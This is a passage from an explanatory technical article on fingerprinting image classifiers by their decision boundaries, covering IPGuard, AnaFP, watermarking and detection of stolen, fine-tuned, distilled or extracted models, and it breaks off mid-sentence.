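# Fingerprinting neural networks by their decision boundaries and responses, and how fingerprints are evaded

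## How can a model be recognised from its answers alone?

Model fingerprinting methods identify a trained neural network by its answers to a prepared set of inputs. The network's owner computes these inputs from the trained model without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list.

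The typical case is a commercial dispute. A company trains a classifier at considerable cost and sells access to it. A rival later opens a service with much the same abilities, and the company suspects that the service runs on a stolen model. The rival will not hand over its weights, so the company can only send pictures to the service and read its answers. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), one of the first fingerprinting methods, is designed for this situation. The owner has full access to the protected model, but the thief may have altered the stolen copy before deploying it. The owner has to determine whether the suspect is a derived model, which was made from the protected model, or an independent model, which somebody trained for the same task without access to the protected one. Cao and colleagues treat a positive result as a reason to collect other evidence or file a lawsuit.

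### Where two good classifiers disagree

A classifier computes one raw score, a logit, for every class and returns the class with the highest. Take a network with only two classes, cat and dog, and imagine every possible picture as a point on a sheet of paper, with similar pictures close together. Cat photographs form a cloud on the left and dog photographs a cloud on the right. Deep inside the left cloud the cat logit might be 4.1 and the dog logit 1.3. Further to the right the first number falls and the second rises, and somewhere between the clouds they tie. The points where they tie form a line across the sheet, and this line is the decision boundary. For a classifier with more classes, Cao and colleagues define it as the set

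$$\{x : Z_i(x) = Z_j(x) \ge Z_t(x) \text{ for some } i \neq j \text{ and every other class } t\}$$

where $Z_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$ for input $x$.

An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has deliberately altered so that it crosses this line. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda but labels an altered version a gibbon with high confidence, although the two look the same to a person.

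In a real network, the decision boundary runs close to ordinary photographs in many directions at once. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each image they looked for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next, and in an ordinarily trained network the change needed to reach the boundary became noticeable only after about fifty directions. An owner who wants inputs near the boundary therefore has many to choose from.

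These inputs are useful because training does not fix the boundary everywhere. It penalises wrong labels on the training pictures, so any line that separates the cats from the dogs is acceptable. Two networks that start from different random weights usually learn different lines, even with the same training data. Both label ordinary photographs correctly, as any accurate classifier would, so those photographs are poor evidence of which network is answering. But one network will label a picture between the two lines a cat, and the other will label it a dog.

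Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, trained ResNet-18, a common image network, several times on CIFAR-10. They drew planes through random triplets of training pictures and compared the labels that two runs gave to 2,500 points in each plane. The runs agreed on 83.7% of the points. Each run was about 95.3% accurate on test pictures, so two runs must agree on at least 90.6% of those pictures, because they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. The networks therefore disagreed more often on points between pictures than on the test pictures themselves.

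Fingerprinting papers slightly overstate this result. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, cite it for the claim that decision boundaries are highly specific to each model. Somepalli and colleagues stress how similar the boundaries are across runs, and find larger differences between families of architecture. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because independent models of the same design agree over most of the input space but not all of it. A fingerprint has to be built from inputs in the minority of places where they disagree.

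### Generating and verifying a fingerprint

A fingerprinting method has two steps. In the first, generation, the owner uses the protected model $P$ to construct $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and records the label $y_i = P(x_i)$ that it gives each one. These inputs, called the fingerprint queries, and their labels make up the fingerprint, which the owner keeps secret. In the second, verification, the owner sends the queries to the suspect model and counts the number $m$ of labels that match the recorded ones. The fraction $m/n$ is the matching rate. If it reaches a threshold chosen beforehand, the owner concludes that the suspect is a derived model.

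Suppose a fingerprint for a ten-class model has 100 queries, each a photograph that the owner has altered until the protected model mislabels it. One suspect model matches the protected model's answers on 93 queries and another on 6. With a threshold of 0.5, the test flags the first and clears the second. The first suspect's seven misses would be consistent with a thief copying the model and then changing it somewhat. The second suspect scores below the roughly ten matches expected from random guessing, because an independent network tends to give an altered photograph its original, correct class, which counts as a mismatch here.

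An intermediate matching rate is hard to judge, and no general formula supplies the threshold for deciding that a suspect model is derived from the owner's. The owner has to collect or train models known to be derived or independent, test them all, and set the threshold between the two groups. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, did this for CIFAR-10 and arrived at thresholds from 63% to 87%, depending on how much the starting images could be altered to make the queries. A suspect with a matching rate of 70% would be judged derived under one of these settings and independent under another.

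Yang and colleagues define the two most important properties of a fingerprint. Robustness means that $P'(x_i) = y_i$ for every modified version $P'$ of the protected model that still performs well. Uniqueness means that $I(x_i) \neq y_i$ for every independent model $I$. Real fingerprints do not achieve either property on every query, so the test counts matches and tolerates some errors. The two properties also conflict, since a query very close to the boundary is distinctive but fragile.

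The owner also wants to use few queries, mainly because a long run of strange pictures is conspicuous. A host who recognises a test can defeat it by refusing the queries or giving false answers, so the queries should be hard to tell apart from normal traffic. Lukas and colleagues make this a formal requirement and call a fingerprint that meets it non-evasive. Cost is hardly a reason to limit queries, since Amazon charged ten cents per thousand classification requests in January 2018, or one cent per hundred.

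### Kinds of theft and kinds of access

A thief can take the weights themselves, perhaps by buying them from an employee or using malware to copy them from the owner's machine. The thief then has the whole protected model and can modify it. Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on new data, and pruning deletes the less important weights to make the network smaller. Both move the decision boundary somewhat while accuracy stays about the same, and a thief may combine them to try to remove the fingerprint.

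The other route, model extraction, needs no break-in. The thief sends a large number of pictures to the owner's public service and trains a new network on the answers. The new network can have a different architecture, and none of its weights come from the protected model. Lukas and colleagues point out that an independent model learns to reproduce the true labels, while an extracted one learns to reproduce the protected model's labels, including its mistakes. Somepalli and colleagues measured a similar effect in distillation, in which a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher. In almost every pairing, the student's decision regions were closer to the teacher's than those of a network with the same design and starting weights trained in the ordinary way. Training on a model's answers therefore reproduces part of its decision boundary, though less than copying the file does.

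Lukas and colleagues assume that an attacker who extracts a model lacks correctly labelled data, as might happen in medicine, where specialists provide the labels. An attacker with enough labelled data could train its own model and would have no need to steal one.

Fingerprinting also depends on what the suspect's service returns. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) orders the possibilities from the top label alone, through a short list of top labels and the full set of probabilities or logits, to gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. Label-only access is the most cautious assumption, because a test that needs only labels also works on services that return more. Probabilities carry much more information per query than labels do.

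*Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Sano, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) identifies a model by the probabilities it returns. The owner alters a picture so that the protected model still gives it the correct class, but assigns a probability of, say, 0.2 to another class chosen in advance. An exact copy returns almost exactly that value. When pictures made for one published network were given to a different one, the relative error was close to 100%. The owner can also give a demonstration to a third party, who names a picture, a class and a probability. The owner then alters the picture so that the suspect model returns that probability, which is very hard to do without having the model itself. The experiments compared exact copies with unrelated networks and did not include fine-tuned copies. A test that relies on precise probabilities could well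 be more fragile under fine-tuning than one that relies on labels.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

Watermarking is an older method than fingerprinting. The owner trains the model to give particular answers to particular inputs, such as a fixed label for a set of abstract images, and later checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. Fingerprinting uses behaviour the model already has.

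Watermarking can reduce a model's accuracy because it trains the model on answers unrelated to its task. Cao and colleagues cite a drop of 0.5% for an ImageNet classifier (ImageNet is a large photograph collection with a thousand classes) after its owner embedded only 20 watermark inputs. An owner also cannot watermark a model that is already in circulation. Fingerprinting avoids both problems because it doesn't change the weights. However, Godinot and colleagues note that fingerprints, unlike watermarks, come with no theoretical guarantee on the rate of false alarms. Owners who watermark a model choose the special answers, so they can estimate how likely an independent model is to give them by chance. Fingerprinting relies on answers the model already gives, and the owner has to find out by experiment how often independent models share them.

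In *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) proposed a method that falls between the two approaches. It is a watermark that an owner can check through a public interface, using inputs near the decision boundary. They reasoned that ordinary training pictures can't identify a model, and that forcing new labels on arbitrary pictures far from the boundary would damage it. The method first applies adversarial changes to training pictures and keeps equal numbers of two kinds: those that now fool the network, and those that have moved towards the boundary but still get the right label. It then fine-tunes the network until every picture gets the right label. This bends the boundary around the pictures that fooled the network, while the others hold it in place elsewhere, which is why the method is called stitching.

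For verification they calculated a threshold. They assumed that an unmarked model is right or wrong on each of these inputs with equal probability, like a coin toss. The chance that such a model makes at most $z$ errors on 100 queries is then

$$2^{-100}\sum_{k=0}^{z}\binom{100}{k}$$

and this stays below 5% up to $z = 41$. A suspect with fewer than 42 errors therefore counts as marked.

In tests on three small networks that read handwritten digits, embedding 100 queries lowered one network's accuracy by 0.8% and barely changed another's. The watermark usually survived compression, but deleting half the weights of one network removed it and left the accuracy at 98.7%. The coin-toss assumption sometimes failed when the adversarial changes were weak, because some unmarked networks read the altered digits correctly and passed the test. Stronger changes solved this, so the guarantee depended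 on the owner's choice of inputs.

Like frontier stitching, fingerprinting searches for inputs near the decision boundary, but it does not fine-tune the model. It needs adversarial examples that fool only the protected model and models derived from it, whereas frontier stitching works best with examples that fool every network except the marked one. Le Merrer and colleagues assumed that the thief starts with an exact copy of the weights, and left model extraction as an open problem.

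### Ownership and integrity

Researchers also use the word "fingerprint" for integrity verification, a test with nearly the opposite aim. The owner has given the model to a cloud provider to run and wants to know whether the provider still serves that same model.

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) uses a model's answers to check whether a provider is running the model its customer expects. A dishonest provider could save money by compressing the model without the customer noticing, since compression can shrink one well-known image network to 1/49 of its size with a 0.33% loss of accuracy. An intruder could also plant a trojan, a hidden change that makes a face-recognition model accept anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses. The usual check on a file, comparing a short code computed from its contents, does not help because the provider would compute the code. The paper instead constructs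 inputs whose outputs shift after even a small change to the weights. This method detected more than 99% of the modifications tested with fewer than ten queries.

One quantity captures the difference from ownership verification. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, define the sensitivity of an input $x$ as the probability that its label changes when somebody modifies the model:

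$$s_T(x) = \Pr_{\theta' \sim T}\left[\hat{y}_{\theta'}(x) \neq \hat{y}_{\theta}(x)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\hat{y}$ for the label that the model returns, and $\theta'$ for one draw from $T$, a range of possible modifications. An integrity query should have a sensitivity close to 1. An ownership query should have a sensitivity close to 0 and still receive a different label from independent models. A score of 93 matches out of 100 is therefore strong evidence of copying when an owner is looking for a thief, but when an owner is checking on a provider, it shows that the model has been changed, since an untouched model would have matched on all 100.

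The provider in an integrity test also has an advantage that a thief may lack, because it received the original model legitimately and can keep a clean copy. If it recognises the test queries, it can answer them from that copy and serve the altered model to everyone else.

Detecting tampering and proving ownership call for different inputs. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* presents an integrity method for services that return only the top label. It looks for points where the boundaries of several classes meet, because a slight shift in any of those boundaries can change the label there. Such points would be of little use for proving ownership, since a thief could change their labels with brief fine-tuning.

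## How close to the decision boundary should a query lie?

Suppose the protected model labels a query image dog, with a dog logit of 3.01 and a cat logit of 3.00. Almost any fine-tuning shifts the logits by more than a hundredth, so a thief's modified copy may well label it cat. The owner could alter the image further, until the dog logit leads by 8, and the label would then survive most modifications. However, independent models may also label the altered image dog, and each one that does would falsely count as a match.

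Moving a query away from the boundary therefore tends to make both derived and independent models match more often. The owner needs a distance at which most derived models still match and few independent ones do. Cao and colleagues looked for this distance by experiment when they designed IPGuard, using one setting for the whole fingerprint. Yang and colleagues calculate it separately for each query in AnaFP, a method they presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

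### How IPGuard finds a query

Trying pictures at random would take far too long, because the boundary occupies a negligible part of the space of all possible pictures. IPGuard instead starts from a picture that the protected model assigns to some class $i$, picks another class $j$, and changes the pixels until $j$ has overtaken $i$ by a set amount. It does this by minimising

$$\text{ReLU}\big(Z_i(x) - Z_j(x) + k\big) + \text{ReLU}\big(\max_{t \neq i,j} Z_t(x) - Z_i(x)\big)$$

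where $\text{ReLU}(s)$ equals $s$ if $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Each term is a penalty that disappears once a condition holds. The left term reaches zero when the logit of $j$ exceeds the logit of $i$ by at least $k$. The right term is zero as long as no other class scores above $i$. When both are zero, the query lies just past the border between $i$ and $j$, with every other class behind them.

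Take a classifier with three classes, a starting picture of a cat, dog as the target class, and $k = 2$. The search might pass through these values:

| Stage | Cat logit | Dog logit | Frog logit | Left term | Right term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Midway | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| End | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the left term is 4.1 − 1.3 + 2 = 4.8. Midway, the changes have pushed the frog logit above the cat logit, which adds a penalty of 0.4. At the end, the dog logit is 2.1 above the cat logit and the frog logit is below both, so the search stops.

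IPGuard gets from one row to the next by computing how a small change in each pixel would affect the sum, then moving all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. It stops as soon as the sum reaches zero, so the final lead is usually not much larger than $k$. Cao and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps per query, but most queries needed only a few.

The number $k$ controls how far past the boundary the query ends up. With $k = 0$, the search could stop at an exact tie. But $k$ is a difference between logits, not a distance between pictures, so a lead of 2 takes a smaller alteration to the picture where the logits change steeply than where they change slowly.

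As Cao and colleagues raised $k$, both modified copies and independent models matched on more queries. The copies gained matches faster at first and the independent models gained them faster later, so the fingerprint distinguished the two best at an intermediate $k$. On ImageNet, its performance had still not begun to decline at $k = 200$.

The owner also has to choose a starting picture and a target class. Cao and colleagues tried starting from training pictures and from random noise, and targeting either a random class or the class with the lowest logit. Training pictures with the lowest-logit class worked best, perhaps because the boundary between a picture and its least likely class is more specific to one model.

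### Measuring robustness and uniqueness together

To compare methods, Cao and colleagues needed a score that reflects both properties. The usual candidate is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen derived model has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen independent one, but it ignores the size of the gap between the rates. A fingerprint on which all derived models match at 0.9 and all independent ones at 0.1 has a perfect AUC of 1, and so does one with rates of 0.55 and 0.45. An owner would much rather have the wider gap, because the models in an experiment are only a sample and the next suspect may score a little higher or lower than any of them.

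Their alternative is the area under the robustness-uniqueness curves, or ARUC. For a threshold $h$ on the matching rate, let $R(h)$ be the share of derived models that the test flags and $U(h)$ the share of independent models that it clears. Raising the threshold lowers $R$ and raises $U$. ARUC averages the smaller of the two over all thresholds:

$$\text{ARUC} = \int_0^1 \min\{R(h), U(h)\}\, dh$$

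In the example with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, both shares equal 1 for every threshold between those values, and one of them is 0 at every other threshold, so the ARUC is 0.8. For the fingerprint with rates of 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.1. An ARUC near 1 means that almost any threshold would work.

### What IPGuard achieved

Cao and colleagues protected one classifier for each of three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in a hundred classes) and ImageNet. They made 15, 14 and 10 modified copies of these classifiers, respectively. They fine-tuned some copies, training either only the last layer or all layers. In others, they reset the last layer to random values before retraining. They also pruned copies by deleting single weights or whole filters (groups of weights that respond to one visual pattern), then retrained what was left. They stopped pruning once accuracy had fallen by more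 than 3%, because an inaccurate classifier is of little use to a thief.

For each of the two smaller collections, they trained 80 independent models. Fifty had the same design as the protected model and differed only in how training started, which makes them the hardest to tell apart from a copy. Twenty were networks with other designs, and ten were random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees. On ImageNet they used ten published networks because they didn't have the resources to train their own. All ten had designs different from the protected model's, so the ImageNet test was easier in this respect.

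Each fingerprint had 100 queries. Increasing the number to 10,000 made almost no difference to the ARUC.

The comparison included random images and three existing attacks that produce adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of fixed size. Its iterative version takes many small steps and stops as soon as the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that gives the target class a chosen lead over the other classes.

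| Method | ARUC, CIFAR-10 | ARUC, CIFAR-100 | ARUC, ImageNet | Time for 100 queries, CIFAR-10 | Time for 100 queries, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.22 | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 11 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5.6 hours | 34 hours |
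| IPGuard | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 38 seconds | 2.1 hours |

On CIFAR-10, every modified copy matched IPGuard's fingerprint on at least 71% of the queries, and no independent model matched on more than 9%. Any threshold between those two figures would have classified all 95 suspects correctly. Eleven of the 15 copies matched on every query. The copy with the lowest score had lost seven sixteenths of its filters, and its accuracy had dropped from 91% to 88%.

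The 9% figure includes the fifty models that share the protected model's design. Somepalli and colleagues found that independent networks of the same design agree over most of the input space, so these low rates result from where IPGuard places its queries.

The two gradient sign methods failed on CIFAR-10 in opposite ways. Queries from the iterative version lie barely across the boundary, and modified copies matched on anywhere from 9% to 99% of them, although no independent model matched on more than 3%. Queries from the single-step version often lie much further past the boundary. Every modified copy matched on at least 74% of those, but one independent model matched on 78%. The Carlini-Wagner attack and IPGuard avoid both problems, and both have a setting for how far the target class leads.

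IPGuard and the Carlini-Wagner attack differ mainly in speed. The Carlini-Wagner attack is slow because it keeps looking for a smaller alteration, so that people won't notice it. IPGuard doesn't need to hide its alterations, which were twice as large on average on CIFAR-100, but it was about 530 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 16 times faster on ImageNet. Speed matters to an owner who updates a model often, since each new version needs a new fingerprint.

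These results are probably somewhat better than an owner would get in practice. For each collection, Cao and colleagues chose the $k$ that gave the best ARUC on the same suspects they were testing, and they tuned the competing methods the same way. An owner has to choose $k$ before seeing the suspect. Cao and colleagues also lacked the resources to test model extraction, and later work found that IPGuard performs badly against it.

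They expected thieves to look for ways to move the boundary a lot without losing much accuracy, and named distillation as a likely one. They thought the contest between owners and thieves might last until stealing a model and hiding the theft takes more resources than training a new one.

The ARUC is much lower on a harder set of suspects. *MarginFinger* (Liu and Zhong, 2024) trains a second network to generate queries at a controlled distance from the boundary. Its suspects included models made by three kinds of extraction and by transfer learning, in which a thief adapts the stolen model to a new task. Its ARUC was 0.186 on CIFAR-10 and 0.153 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, which still improved on the best earlier method by 400% and 380%. IPGuard's 0.94 measures how well it handles fine-tuning, retraining and pruning, and is weak evidence of how well it handles other kinds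 of theft.

### Deriving the distance for each query

When a thief modifies the model, some parts of the boundary shift more than others. A single value of $k$ for all queries doesn't account for this, so AnaFP calculates a value for each picture.

The calculation begins with an anchor, a training picture that the protected model classifies correctly and with a wide lead. AnaFP then finds the smallest alteration $\delta$ that changes the protected model's label, using the Carlini-Wagner attack. Adding $\delta$ to the anchor gives a point on the boundary. To move the query past it, AnaFP multiplies the alteration by a stretch factor $\tau$ greater than 1:

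$$x^\star = x^a + \tau\,\delta$$

Here $x^a$ is the anchor, $x^\star$ is the finished query, and $d$ is the Euclidean length of the pixel change $\delta$. A stretch factor of $\tau = 1$ leaves the query on the boundary, and $\tau = 3$ puts it $3d$ from the anchor, which is $2d$ past the boundary. The question is which values of $\tau$ give a robust and unique query.

Robustness sets the lower limit on the query's distance from the boundary. Suppose the anchor is labelled cat and the query is labelled dog. The two logits are equal on the boundary. Let $c$ be the rate at which the dog logit minus the cat logit grows as the image moves past the boundary, perpendicular to it. The shortest path to a boundary meets it at a right angle, so $\delta$ points in that direction. The query lies $(\tau - 1)d$ past the boundary, so its dog logit exceeds its cat logit by roughly $c(\tau - 1)d$.

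Now let $e$ be the largest amount by which a thief's modifications can change any single logit at the query. In the worst case, they lower the dog logit by $e$ and raise the cat logit by $e$, so the lead shrinks by $2e$. Dog stays ahead of cat if

$$c(\tau - 1)d > 2e, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \tau > 1 + \frac{2e}{c\,d}$$

Uniqueness sets the upper limit. Independent models should go on labelling the altered picture a cat. Let $m$ be the smallest lead that the cat logit has over every other logit at the anchor, in any independent model. Let $L$ be the largest change in the logits of such a model per unit of distance between the anchor and the query. (Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz constant.) The query is $\tau d$ away from the anchor, so no logit can have changed by more than $L\tau d$. At worst, the cat logit falls by this much and a rival rises by the same amount. Cat stays ahead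 if

$$m - 2L\tau d > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \tau < \frac{m}{2L\,d}$$

With $e = 0.5$, $c = 4$, $d = 0.25$, $m = 6$ and $L = 3$, the lower limit is $1 + 1/1 = 2$ and the upper limit is $6/1.5 = 4$. If the owner picks $\tau = 3$, dog leads by about $4 \times 2 \times 0.25 = 2$ in the protected model. A thief's modifications can remove at most 1, so dog still leads by at least about 1. In an independent model, the cat's lead of 6 shrinks by at most $2 \times 3 \times 0.75 = 4.5$, which leaves at least 1.5, so the query passes both tests.

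Multiplying both limits by $d$ turns them into distances from the anchor:

$$d + \frac{2e}{c} < \tau d < \frac{m}{2L}$$

The query must therefore lie more than $2e/c$ past the boundary but within $m/(2L)$ of the anchor. In the example, it can lie between 0.25 and 0.75 past the boundary. If a thief's modifications could change a logit by 2 instead of 0.5, the lower limit on $\tau$ would rise to 5, and no value of $\tau$ would satisfy both conditions. AnaFP discards anchors for which no value works.

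This also explains why anchors need a wide lead. Images that the protected model classifies easily tend to be easy for other networks too, which makes $m$ large. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues got no usable queries from anchors with a lead below 2.5, three from those between 2.5 and 5, and 57 from those above 5.

When a range of values of $\tau$ remains, AnaFP picks the one furthest from both limits. In the example, this would be 3 if the lower limit stayed fixed, but the limit changes with $\tau$ because $e$ describes the logits at the query, and the query moves whenever $\tau$ changes. AnaFP therefore tries 500 values and checks each against its own lower limit.

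The expression for dog's lead treats the logits as changing linearly, which is only approximately true away from the boundary. The lower limit compares only dog with cat, so it doesn't rule out that a third class, close behind dog in the protected model, could overtake it in a modified copy. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same trade-off with queries near the point where several boundaries meet, which brings all the other classes into the calculation. The upper limit is stricter than necessary, because an independent model that classifies the query as a frog also fails to match the protected model.

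### From guarantees to estimates

If the five numbers were known exactly, the upper limit would be a guarantee and the lower limit would nearly be one. The owner can measure $c$ and $d$ on the protected model. But $e$ is a maximum over every modification a thief might make, and $m$ and $L$ are extremes over every independent model anyone might train, and no owner can examine all of these modifications and models.

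Yang and colleagues use two small pools of models as stand-ins. They estimate $e$ from six derived models, made by fine-tuning and distillation, and $m$ and $L$ from six independent models with two designs. A seventh independent model may well have a smaller lead at some anchor than any of the six, and the limit would then be wrong for that model. The estimate of $L$ is also rough, because it compares each model's logits at the anchor and at the boundary point, although the query lies further out.

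Even with only six independent models, the worst cases turned out to be too strict. When Yang and colleagues used values close to the extremes, such as the 10th percentile of the leads for $m$ and the 90th percentile of the rates of change for $L$, not a single anchor gave a valid query. They had to relax both:

| Percentile for $m$ | Percentile for $L$ | Valid queries | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 90th | 0 | none |
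| 20th | 80th | 0 | none |
| 30th | 70th | 11 | 0.848 |
| 50th | 50th | 56 | 0.957 |
| 70th | 30th | 228 | 0.951 |
| 90th | 10th | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The main CIFAR-10 experiments use the 50th percentile, the median. About half of the independent models in the pool then have a smaller lead at the anchor than the formula assumes, and about half have logits that change faster. The formula no longer guarantees anything about these models, but they won't necessarily match the fingerprint, because the derivation assumes that the logits shift in the least favourable way. The formula still gives a reasoned way to pick a distance, but experiments have to show whether that distance works.

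There, the method was fairly insensitive to the owner's setup choices. The AUC stopped changing much once each pool had more than six models. It was still 0.912 with less varied pools, which contained only fine-tuned copies and independent models with the same design as the protected model.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the calculation helps. In one variant they gave every query the same gap between its two highest probabilities, which is similar to IPGuard's single $k$. This variant did better than setting $\tau$ exactly at the lower or the upper limit for every anchor, but worse than the full method. Part of the full method's advantage comes from discarding anchors for which no distance works.

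### AnaFP against earlier schemes

For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues made 120 derived models by six kinds of modification and trained 120 independent ones, none of which had been in the pools. They ran AnaFP and six earlier schemes, including IPGuard and MarginFinger, on image classifiers and on a network for handwritten digits. On a network that classifies proteins represented as graphs, they compared AnaFP only with IPGuard and one other scheme, because the remaining four cannot be applied directly to graphs. AnaFP had the highest AUC each time:

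| Task | AnaFP | IPGuard | Best earlier scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.957 | 0.715 | 0.878 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.725 | 0.850 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.963 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Proteins | 0.926 | 0.636 | 0.854 |

These averages hide large differences between modifications. The next table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 for each one and adds a seventh, which combines pruning and distillation. In adversarial training, the thief trains the copy on a mixture of ordinary pictures and adversarial examples. This particularly threatens fingerprints made from adversarial examples.

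| Modification | AnaFP | IPGuard | Best earlier scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.741 | 0.923 |
| Adversarial training | 0.983 | 0.616 | 0.783 |
| Adding noise to the weights, then fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.679 | 0.895 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.989 | 0.671 | 0.876 |
| Distillation | 0.756 | 0.559 | 0.679 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 0.689 | 0.596 | 0.636 |

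The methods barely differ under pruning alone, where all scored at least 0.999. AnaFP's advantage is largest under adversarial training, where its AUC is 0.2 higher than the best competitor's.

IPGuard's score for fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, in which every fine-tuned CIFAR-10 copy matched on all 100 queries. Yang and colleagues protected a different network and fine-tuned it for 200 passes through the data, which may have moved the boundary further than Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning did. The value of $k$ may also have contributed. IPGuard's results for fine-tuning also varied much more between repetitions than AnaFP's, with a standard deviation of 0.113 against 0.008. An owner who relies on IPGuard should probably not expect the near-perfect separation reported in the original paper.

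AnaFP's calculation takes longer than IPGuard's search. For ResNet-18, AnaFP took 33 minutes and IPGuard about one minute, though the slowest earlier scheme took almost five hours. AnaFP also works only for classifiers, because a model that predicts a continuous quantity, such as a price, has no boundaries between classes.

All the methods are weakest against distillation, because the student network's boundary is a new approximation to the old one rather than a shifted version of it. Yang and colleagues included distilled models in the pool they used to estimate $e$, but this did not solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, AnaFP caught 80% of the distilled models and wrongly flagged 22% of the independent ones. On CIFAR-100, its AUC for distillation was 0.596, about the same as the best earlier scheme's 0.598 and not far above chance.

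## Can queries expose a model trained on another model's answers?

An extracted model is a new network that a thief trains on the protected model's answers. It has its own decision boundary, and those answers are its only link to the protected model, so a fingerprint can expose it only through the parts of the original boundary that the answers reveal.

For the simplest classifiers, a model's answers can reveal its entire decision boundary. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows this for linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a weight, add up the results and a constant, and choose between two classes by the sign of the total. Suppose the protected model computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$. A thief who sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets back the totals 1, 3 and −2. The first total is the constant, and subtracting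 it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −3, so the thief has the exact boundary. If the service had returned only the signs, the thief would know that the first two totals were positive and the third negative, which is true of infinitely many other lines.

A neural network's answers convey only part of its decision boundary. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher network to read digits on plain, coloured and photographic backgrounds, then trained student networks on plain digits only. They measured how much the teacher's and students' labels overlapped on planes drawn through triplets of pictures. On coloured digits, the overlap was 0.42 for a student trained without the teacher's answers and 0.67 for one trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's answers about plain digits therefore carried information about its boundary among coloured digits, which were absent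 from the student's training data.

Ordinary adversarial examples detect little of this inheritance. When Ojha and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs until they fooled a teacher, the same pictures fooled an independent network 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. There was no increase when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, which has a very different design. The students in these tests also learned from the correct labels, so a thief without labels might produce a closer copy. Still, a difference of four to eight percentage points gives an owner only weak evidence of copying.

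Points on the boundary itself do not transfer well to extracted models either. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) constructed inputs for which a protected model's two highest probabilities were practically equal. In extracted models, the two highest probabilities for these inputs were clearly different, so the boundary had moved away from them.

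This weakens IPGuard, which places its queries just past the boundary. Lukas and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 models retrained on a protected model's labels. These derived models matched the protected model on 17.6% of the queries on average, compared with 16.3% for independent models, and the AUC was 0.63. Peng and colleagues also tested IPGuard on extracted models and got AUCs of 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on Tiny-ImageNet. Detection also depends on the thief's access. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Godinot and colleagues found that IPGuard caught 64% of models extracted from probabilities but only 12% of those extracted from labels.

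### Queries that transfer only to derived models

Lukas and colleagues suspected that some adversarial examples carry over to derived models and not to independent ones. They call these examples conferrable. To find them, they first needed a way to score a query. Let $\text{Transfer}(M, x; t)$ be the share of models in a group $M$ that give the query $x$ the target label $t$. With $D$ for a group of derived models and $I$ for a group of independent ones, the score is

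$$\text{Confer}(x; t) = \text{Transfer}(D, x; t)\,\big(1 - \text{Transfer}(I, x; t)\big)$$

This score is the chance that a randomly chosen derived model gives the target label and a randomly chosen independent model does not. If 9 of 10 derived models and 2 of 10 independent models label a query "dog", the target label, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If all twenty label it "dog", the score is 0 because the query does not distinguish the two groups.

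No known method can calculate from the protected model alone whether a query will transfer, so the owner has to train stand-ins for the models they might encounter later. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 derived models on labels from the protected model and 18 independent ones on the true labels. All 36 had the same design as the protected model.

The next step is to search for pictures with a high score on these local models. A count of labels is no use for this, because it stays constant under most small changes to a picture and then suddenly jumps. The method uses probabilities instead. For each class $t$, let $A_t$ be the average probability in the local derived models and $B_t$ the average in the local independent ones. The product $A_t(1 - B_t)$, rescaled so that the values for all classes add up to 1, gives a smooth version of the score, $E_t$. The search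 then changes the pixels to minimise

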